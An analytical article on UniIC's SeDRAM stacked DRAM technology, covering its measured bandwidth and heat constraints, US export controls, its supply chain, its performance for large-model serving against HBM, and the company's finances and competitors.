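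Others have repeated these numbers with less of this context. Zvi Or-Bach, who heads the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, quotes a speech in which Xu Dawen, founder of the Chinese chip firm Seehi, says the chip is "9 times faster" than "the CPU version" and over 300 times as efficient. Or-Bach himself says the paper claimed an improvement of more than 1,000 times in AI computing, but none of the paper's results is that large.

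### Two layers of DRAM

All of these chips had one layer of DRAM, so their capacity depended on the area of the die. *A 135 GBps/Gbit 0.66 pJ/bit Stacked Embedded DRAM with Multilayer Arrays* (2023) described a way to add more layers. Wang, Yu and colleagues presented it at the Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits, another of the field's main conferences.

The manufacturer bonds the first DRAM die to the logic die face to face, as before, then thins the DRAM die from the back and bonds another on top. Signals from the upper DRAM die pass through the lower one in mini-TSVs, smaller versions of the TSVs in an HBM stack. Jiang, Jia and colleagues describe each signal's route as a pair of bonds, a mini-TSV and another pair of bonds.

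Both DRAM dies have the same design, so UniIC needs only one set of masks for them. Each also has its own data connections to the logic, so a second layer adds bandwidth as well as capacity. But unlike hybrid bonds, which sit above the circuits, mini-TSVs go through the silicon, so the designers have to leave room for them among the transistors on the lower die.

The increase in bandwidth per gigabit, from 34 to 135 GB/s, comes from changes inside the DRAM. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SSA-over-array (SSoA)*, use the 2023 design as their baseline and list 2,048 connections per gigabit at 530 MHz, with one bit per clock cycle:

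2,048 × 530 Mb/s ÷ 8 ≈ 135.7 GB/s

Both factors are about twice their 2020 values. The baseline has 16 banks per gigabit, while Alibaba's chip had eight. Each bank has 128 connections, so halving the size of the banks doubles the number of connections per gigabit. Smaller banks also shorten the wires, which may partly explain why the energy fell from 0.88 to 0.66 pJ/bit.

The claimed 27.7-fold gain over HBM3 refers to bandwidth per gigabit, a measure that favours small memories. Wang, Jiang and colleagues put HBM3 at 4.7 GB/s per gigabit, and

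(135 − 4.7) ÷ 4.7 ≈ 27.7

so the number is the size of the increase. The ratio itself is 28.7. In total bandwidth, 6.6 gigabits of the new memory, less than one gigabyte, would match the 896 GB/s of an HBM3 stack that holds 24 gigabytes.

### What UniIC measured

Jiang, Jia and colleagues published the clearest measurements of a two-layer stack in 2024. They bonded two layers of 25-nanometre DRAM to a logic die, wrote various patterns into both layers and read them back at increasing clock speeds until errors appeared. The layer next to the logic die worked with a clock period as short as 1.64 nanoseconds (610 MHz), and the far layer with 1.68 nanoseconds (595 MHz). Both speeds are above the 530 MHz on which the headline bandwidth is based.

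Across 12 sets of samples, the far layer's shortest period was on average 27 picoseconds longer. This roughly matches the 31 to 62 picoseconds of interference in the researchers' simulations, but the sample is small, and they acknowledge that manufacturing differences and measurement errors also affect the result.

The memory cells stored real data, but the logic die contained only test circuits. The experiment showed that a second layer works at nearly the speed of the first. It didn't show a processor using the full bandwidth, or how the memory behaves next to a hot processor.

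The evidence for taller stacks is weaker, because Jiang, Jia and colleagues only simulated stacks of four and eight DRAM layers. In those simulations, interference grew with each added layer. They also simulated faster connections, because UniIC plans to have the DRAM fetch 8 or 16 bits at a time for each connection, as ordinary memory does. Above 2 Gb/s the signals began to deteriorate, mainly because of reflections. Faster connections would therefore bring back some of the signal problems that SeDRAM avoids by using slower connections.

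### Heat

DRAM cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, so the chip has to refresh them more often, and it can't read or write a bank while refreshing it. Ordinary DDR4 memory refreshes every cell within 64 milliseconds at up to 85°C and twice as often above that. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (2026) also uses 85°C as the usual limit for DRAM stacked on a processor. Processors can run hotter, so the memory's limit applies to the whole stack.

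In an HBM package, the memory is beside the processor and much of the heat goes straight into the cooler. SeDRAM is a few micrometres from the processor and reaches almost the same temperature. If the DRAM is on top, the processor's heat has to pass through it to reach the cooler. Yole SystemPlus found the logic on top in the Jasminer X4. This arrangement lets the processor lose heat more directly but leaves the DRAM underneath nearly as hot.

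The memory also produces heat, which increases with bandwidth. At 135 GB/s and 0.66 pJ/bit, each gigabit of the 2023 design uses about 0.7 watts, three times as much as in 2020, because the bandwidth quadrupled while the energy per bit fell by only a quarter. Jiang, Bai and colleagues have since proposed moving some of the DRAM's amplifiers onto the logic die to reach as much as 168 terabits per second per gigabit. Even at 0.66 pJ/bit, that would take 111 watts per gigabit. Cooling would matter more than the number of connections well before a real chip reached that bandwidth.

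So far, SeDRAM has been on processors that are easy to cool. The A-SSCC chip's 55 watts amount to less than 0.07 watts per square millimetre, and the X4 produces about half as much heat per square millimetre. Nvidia's Rubin, a current AI processor, reportedly has a power rating of 2,300 watts, raised from 1,800, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. That is about 42 times the A-SSCC chip's power. Rubin's HBM uses some of it and the rest is spread over two large computing dies, but each square millimetre of processor still produces well over ten times as much heat as in the A-SSCC chip.

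Simulations suggest that putting DRAM on such a processor would be hard. Imec modelled HBM stacks on top of a GPU, and TechRadar's *HBM on GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators* reports a peak of 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C for the usual side-by-side arrangement under the same cooling. Halving the GPU's clock speed helped bring the peak below 100°C but slowed AI training. A combination of measures, including cooling from both sides, brought it down to 70.8°C. *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (2026) uses a different model, in which a silicon structure that carries heat out of the stack lowered the peak from 121.7 to 103.4°C, still too hot for DRAM.

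These temperatures don't apply directly to SeDRAM, which has fewer layers than an HBM stack and no solder between them. A processor can also be designed to stay within the temperature limit. The accelerator in *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* has four layers of bonded DRAM and stays below 75°C in simulation. UniIC's customers could do the same with more chips that each use less power, but they would then need fast links between the chips, which the Ethereum miners did not need.

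## 2024 to 2026: export controls, suppliers and the comparison with HBM

The end of Ethereum mining cut UniIC's SeDRAM sales from 748 million yuan in 2022 to about 64,000 yuan in the first nine months of 2023, according to 紫光国芯. UniIC turned to AI, but Chinese chip designers could still buy HBM from Korea. In December 2024 the US government moved to cut off that supply, which gave the designers a stronger reason to consider memory bonded to logic.

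### The US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, issued its HBM rule on 2 December 2024. Exporters need a licence to send China any HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" (bandwidth divided by the area of the package or stack) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, with a narrow exception for densities below 3.3. An HBM3 stack with an area of roughly 120 square millimetres and a bandwidth of 896 GB/s has a density of about 7.5. The rule also covers Korean stacks, because their makers use American technology.

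DRAM above the threshold counts as HBM even if it doesn't follow JEDEC's standard, so SeDRAM could qualify. Its published figures fall on both sides of the line:

| Design | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | GB/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasminer X4 processor | up to 1,000 | 678 | up to 1.5 |
| 48-gigabit chip of 2021 | 1,596 | over 800 | just under 2.0 |
| Alibaba's chip of 2022 | 1,382 | 602 | 2.3 |
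| 2023 design, one gigabit in one layer | 135 | 16 (assumed) | 8.4 |

The last row assumes that the 2023 design is as dense as Alibaba's chip. The 2023 design is probably less dense because its banks are smaller, but a gigabit would have to take up more than four times the area to bring the figure below 2.

The HBM rule exempts a chip that combines memory and logic if its main function is processing, and BIS controls such chips by their computing power instead. All three finished chips in the table would probably qualify for the exemption. The rule is harder to apply to a DRAM wafer shipped to China for bonding. The wafer has no package, and no circuit can use its full bandwidth until the logic wafer is attached, so it isn't obvious how to calculate its bandwidth density.

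A separate rule restricts the equipment that factories in China can buy if they make advanced chips. Since a January 2025 amendment, DRAM has counted as advanced if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The memory cell is smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres.
- The die stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre.
- The die has more than 3,000 TSVs.

SeDRAM's 25-nanometre DRAM is far from meeting either of the first two criteria. A standard DRAM cell covers about six times the square of the process dimension, which is about 0.00375 square micrometres at 25 nanometres, and Alibaba's chip stores only 0.0625 gigabits per square millimetre.

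The TSV limit is more of a problem. With 2,048 data connections per gigabit, even a two-gigabit upper die needs 4,096 mini-TSVs through the die below it. Adding layers could therefore make an older type of DRAM die count as advanced under US rules. The factory that makes the mini-TSVs, presumably XMC's in Wuhan, could then have trouble buying American equipment.

XMC's parent, the flash-memory maker YMTC, has been on the US Entity List since December 2022. The listing limits what YMTC can buy from American suppliers. XMC is no longer UniIC's sister company, because a state investor from Hubei province took over Unigroup's 51% stake in YMTC in March 2022.

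### Who makes SeDRAM

UniIC named the manufacturers in 2024, when a stock exchange asked about the mining business, though its 2025 annual report doesn't identify them. Powerchip made the DRAM wafers and shipped them to XMC, which bonded them to logic wafers. XMC also made the 55-nanometre logic wafers. The 40-nanometre wafers for SunLune came from SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has been on the Entity List since 2020. TechInsights attributed the logic in SunLune's mining machine to XMC, but UniIC is more likely to be right because it bought the wafers.

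The filing also breaks down the 537 million yuan that UniIC spent on one group of mining chips. XMC received 38% and Powerchip 36%, and most of the rest went to packaging and testing firms. Over half of the money went to Taiwanese companies.

Bonding was a fairly small part of the cost. In 2022 XMC charged about 6,200 yuan to bond a pair of wafers, half the price of the 55-nanometre logic wafer. UniIC expected 52 working chips per bonded wafer, so bonding cost about 120 yuan for a chip that sold for around 1,850.

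UniIC still depends heavily on Powerchip. In 2025 the Powerchip group received 621 million yuan, or 34.88% of UniIC's purchases, according to 紫光国芯. That figure includes wafers for ordinary DRAM, so it doesn't show how much SeDRAM UniIC ordered. ChangXin (CXMT) is the obvious mainland alternative, but it competes with UniIC in DRAM, and UniIC would have to redesign its memory for CXMT's process. A second mainland supplier may be easier to find for bonding than for DRAM. XMC was UniIC's only mainland bonding supplier during the mining boom, but SMIC had started its own hybrid-bonding project by 2024.

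SeDRAM removes the need for Korean HBM but requires wafers from abroad. Those wafers are made with an old process and are much less likely to need a US licence than an HBM stack, but a change in Taiwanese or American policy could still stop shipments.

### Running a 70 GB model

Large language models are a good test of memory because an ordinary one uses all its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, producing each token requires reading 70 GB from memory.

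UniIC's 48-gigabit chip holds 6 GB and can read it all in about 3.8 milliseconds, compared with 27 milliseconds for the 24 GB HBM3 stack from 2022. The model needs twelve such chips or three HBM3 stacks. If all twelve chips read their share at once, generating a token takes 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 26 milliseconds for the three stacks.

A current HBM processor closes the gap. Nvidia gives its Rubin 288 GB of HBM4 and a bandwidth of 22 TB/s:

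| | Twelve 48-gigabit chips | One Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (GB) | 72 | 288 |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 19.2 | 22 |
| Time to read 70 GB (ms) | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Space left after the weights (GB) | 2 | 218 |

A model uses the remaining memory to store data about every token in a conversation. For a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, this data takes up about 0.33 MB per token at 16-bit precision. The twelve chips have room for about 6,000 tokens, compared with about 665,000 for Rubin.

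With that much room, Rubin can serve many people at once and read the weights only once for all of them. Suppose 80 people each have a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Rubin reads about 280 GB to give each of them one more token. This takes 12.7 milliseconds, so it produces about 6,300 tokens per second in total. The twelve SeDRAM chips can't hold even one conversation that long. With a shorter one, they produce about 270 tokens per second.

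Forty-seven SeDRAM chips could hold all 80 conversations and read everything in 3.7 milliseconds, more than three times as fast as Rubin, but arithmetic would then limit their speed. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so matching the memory's speed would require about 3,000 trillion operations per second, or 64 trillion per chip. A die covered with copies of Alibaba's 55-nanometre engines would perform about 30 trillion. Using SeDRAM's full bandwidth for this kind of work therefore requires a more advanced logic process, which means more heat and tighter export controls.

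The estimates also assume that the chips exchange results instantly. If each chip holds a slice of every layer of the model, all of them can work on the same token at once, but they have to exchange results about 160 times per token in an 80-layer model. At an assumed 5 microseconds per exchange, this adds 0.8 milliseconds, and at 20 microseconds it nearly doubles the time per token. If each chip holds several complete layers instead, the chips make few exchanges but have to take turns, so a single user waits 44 milliseconds per token.

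SeDRAM looks much better with a small model. A 4 GB model fits on one 48-gigabit chip and can be read from it 400 times per second, compared with about 13 times from an ordinary DDR5 module. This would suit a robot or personal computer that serves one user and needs quick answers. Recommendation systems could also benefit if their most-used data fits on the chip. HBM is the better choice for training and for serving large models to many people. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 GB, or the capacity of 187 of the SeDRAM chips or four Rubin GPUs.

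UniIC's newer designs would narrow the difference. 何 reports UniIC's claim that SeDRAM can give a processor tens of terabytes per second of bandwidth. At 135 GB/s per gigabit, 20 TB/s would require 148 gigabits (18.5 GB) of DRAM. If the density matches that of Alibaba's chip, this capacity would need three layers on a die of the largest normal size. The claim is plausible in theory, but UniIC has published measurements only for two layers.

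### Half a million chips, then very few

UniIC says it was the first company in the world to mass-produce stacked DRAM, and 上证报中国证券网's *存储芯片细分龙头冲刺A股！市场为何关注？* (2026) repeats the claim. The dates support it for DRAM bonded to logic. UniIC began delivering mining chips in January 2021, and its closest rival, Taiwan's AP Memory, announced a similar product that August.

SeDRAM brought in 595 million yuan in 2021, a quarter of UniIC's revenue, and its share rose to almost a third in 2022. It provided more than half of the company's gross profit in both years. SunLune was the better-known customer, but Yami Electronics, a small company in Xi'an, and an associated Hong Kong firm bought 527,000 chips for 975 million yuan, nearly three quarters of SeDRAM sales over the two years.

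The exchange asked whether these sales were real, because Yami had only 15 employees registered for social insurance and the Hong Kong firm was founded in 2021. UniIC's broker and auditors traced every order from the two companies, visited Yami's contractors and concluded that the sales were genuine. UniIC wrote off the full value of its 69 million yuan of unsold SeDRAM stock. It couldn't sell the memory for another purpose because each piece was already bonded to mining logic.

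The AI projects that followed were much smaller. In early 2024 UniIC expected 12 million yuan from a project with the University of Science and Technology of China and 15 to 25 million from developing an AI chip with an unnamed Chinese customer. These sums are reasonable for early design work, but they aren't evidence that anyone had ordered large numbers of chips.

The annual report for 2025 has no separate figure for SeDRAM. Revenue rose 55% to 1.83 billion yuan, and UniIC made a profit of 112 million yuan after a loss the year before. The company credits a strong memory market, and its largest product group was memory modules and similar products. Research spending fell by 14%, and the number of research staff fell from 214 to 152. According to 全国股转系统 (2024), the exchange where UniIC's shares trade, the company had 267 research staff in September 2023. The exchange was questioning how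 UniIC counted its research costs at the time, so some of the decline may come from reclassifying staff, but a company preparing to produce a difficult new memory in volume would normally be hiring.

In its application to list in Beijing, which the exchange had accepted by early July 2026, UniIC also gives priority to standard memory. It wants to raise 1.15 billion yuan and plans to spend 517 million on standard memory and 220 million on custom memory, which presumably includes SeDRAM. *Amid a memory supercycle, CXMT rival UniIC pushes for mainland IPO* (Cao, 2026) reports that CXMT's listing was for 29.5 billion yuan, so UniIC is seeking about 4% as much.

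UniIC's independence then became a problem for the application. On 1 September the securities regulator in Shaanxi province issued a formal warning to UniIC, its parent group and three executives. 中金在线's *紫光国芯扭亏拟募11.5亿研发扩产 独立性认定遭监管警示或成IPO阻碍* (2026) reports that UniIC had to submit board matters and budgets to the group for approval, although its annual report described it as independent. It had also disclosed 8.5 million yuan of purchases from related companies late. UniIC published its first reply to the Beijing exchange's questions in November.

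Money is less of a problem for UniIC than it was. The company forecast a profit of 616 to 681 million yuan for the first half of 2026, at least five times its profit for all of 2025. The profit could pay for SeDRAM development, but high DRAM prices also make it tempting to use Powerchip's wafers and UniIC's remaining engineers for ordinary memory.

### Other routes to the same bandwidth

Chinese companies are also trying to make HBM itself. CXMT and the packaging firm Tongfu produced what UniIC describes as China's first HBM in May 2023. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950PR processor would use 128 GB of Huawei's own HBM with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. UniIC's 48-gigabit chip had the same bandwidth four years earlier but less than a twentieth of the capacity, so Huawei's memory is more useful for a large model.

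Several Chinese firms have announced AI chips with DRAM stacked on the processor. The most detailed figures are for the DF1000, an accelerator from DFSX. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the chip uses a 14-nanometre process and performs 520 trillion operations per second, with up to 6.4 TB/s of bandwidth from hybrid-bonded DRAM and 900 GB/s for links to other chips. The DF1000 has less than a third of Rubin's memory bandwidth, but it is a much more capable AI processor than any published SeDRAM chip.

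Qianhe Yibang, a company that grew out of the games firm NetEase, has gone further in stacking. In August 2026 it announced a working chip with four DRAM layers on one logic layer, intended mainly for cloud gaming, according to 雷峰网's *谦合益邦打造全球首款4层3D DRAM存算一体芯片*. The company claims a tenfold gain in bandwidth over conventional designs but gives no absolute figure. It had just raised over 2 billion yuan, nearly twice what UniIC is seeking from its listing. The same month, Guangyu Xinchen said that its TC1000 processors for AI in local devices had entered mass-production deployment (Hsiao, 2026, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*).

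None of these AI chips is publicly known to use UniIC's memory. The DF1000 has the most suggestive link to UniIC, because DFSX calls it a "software-defined" near-memory chip and UniIC earned 27 million yuan in 2022 from a project with almost the same description. But DFSX also says its supply chain is entirely domestic. If that means mainland China, the DRAM can't come from Powerchip's factories in Taiwan. The chips known to contain UniIC's stacked memory are still the mining processors and research chips of 2021 and 2022.

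Foreign memory companies are now interested in stacked DRAM too, mainly for smaller devices, where limited capacity matters least. SK hynix is hiring engineers in California to design DRAM-on-logic chips with American customers for uses that include on-device AI, according to *SK Hynix seeks US engineers for 3D stacked DRAM push* (Wang, 2026). PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer backed by the DRAM maker Nanya, plans to ship hybrid-bonded memory in 2027 and relies on design fees until then, according to *Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026). Its business resembles UniIC's, except that its backer owns DRAM factories.
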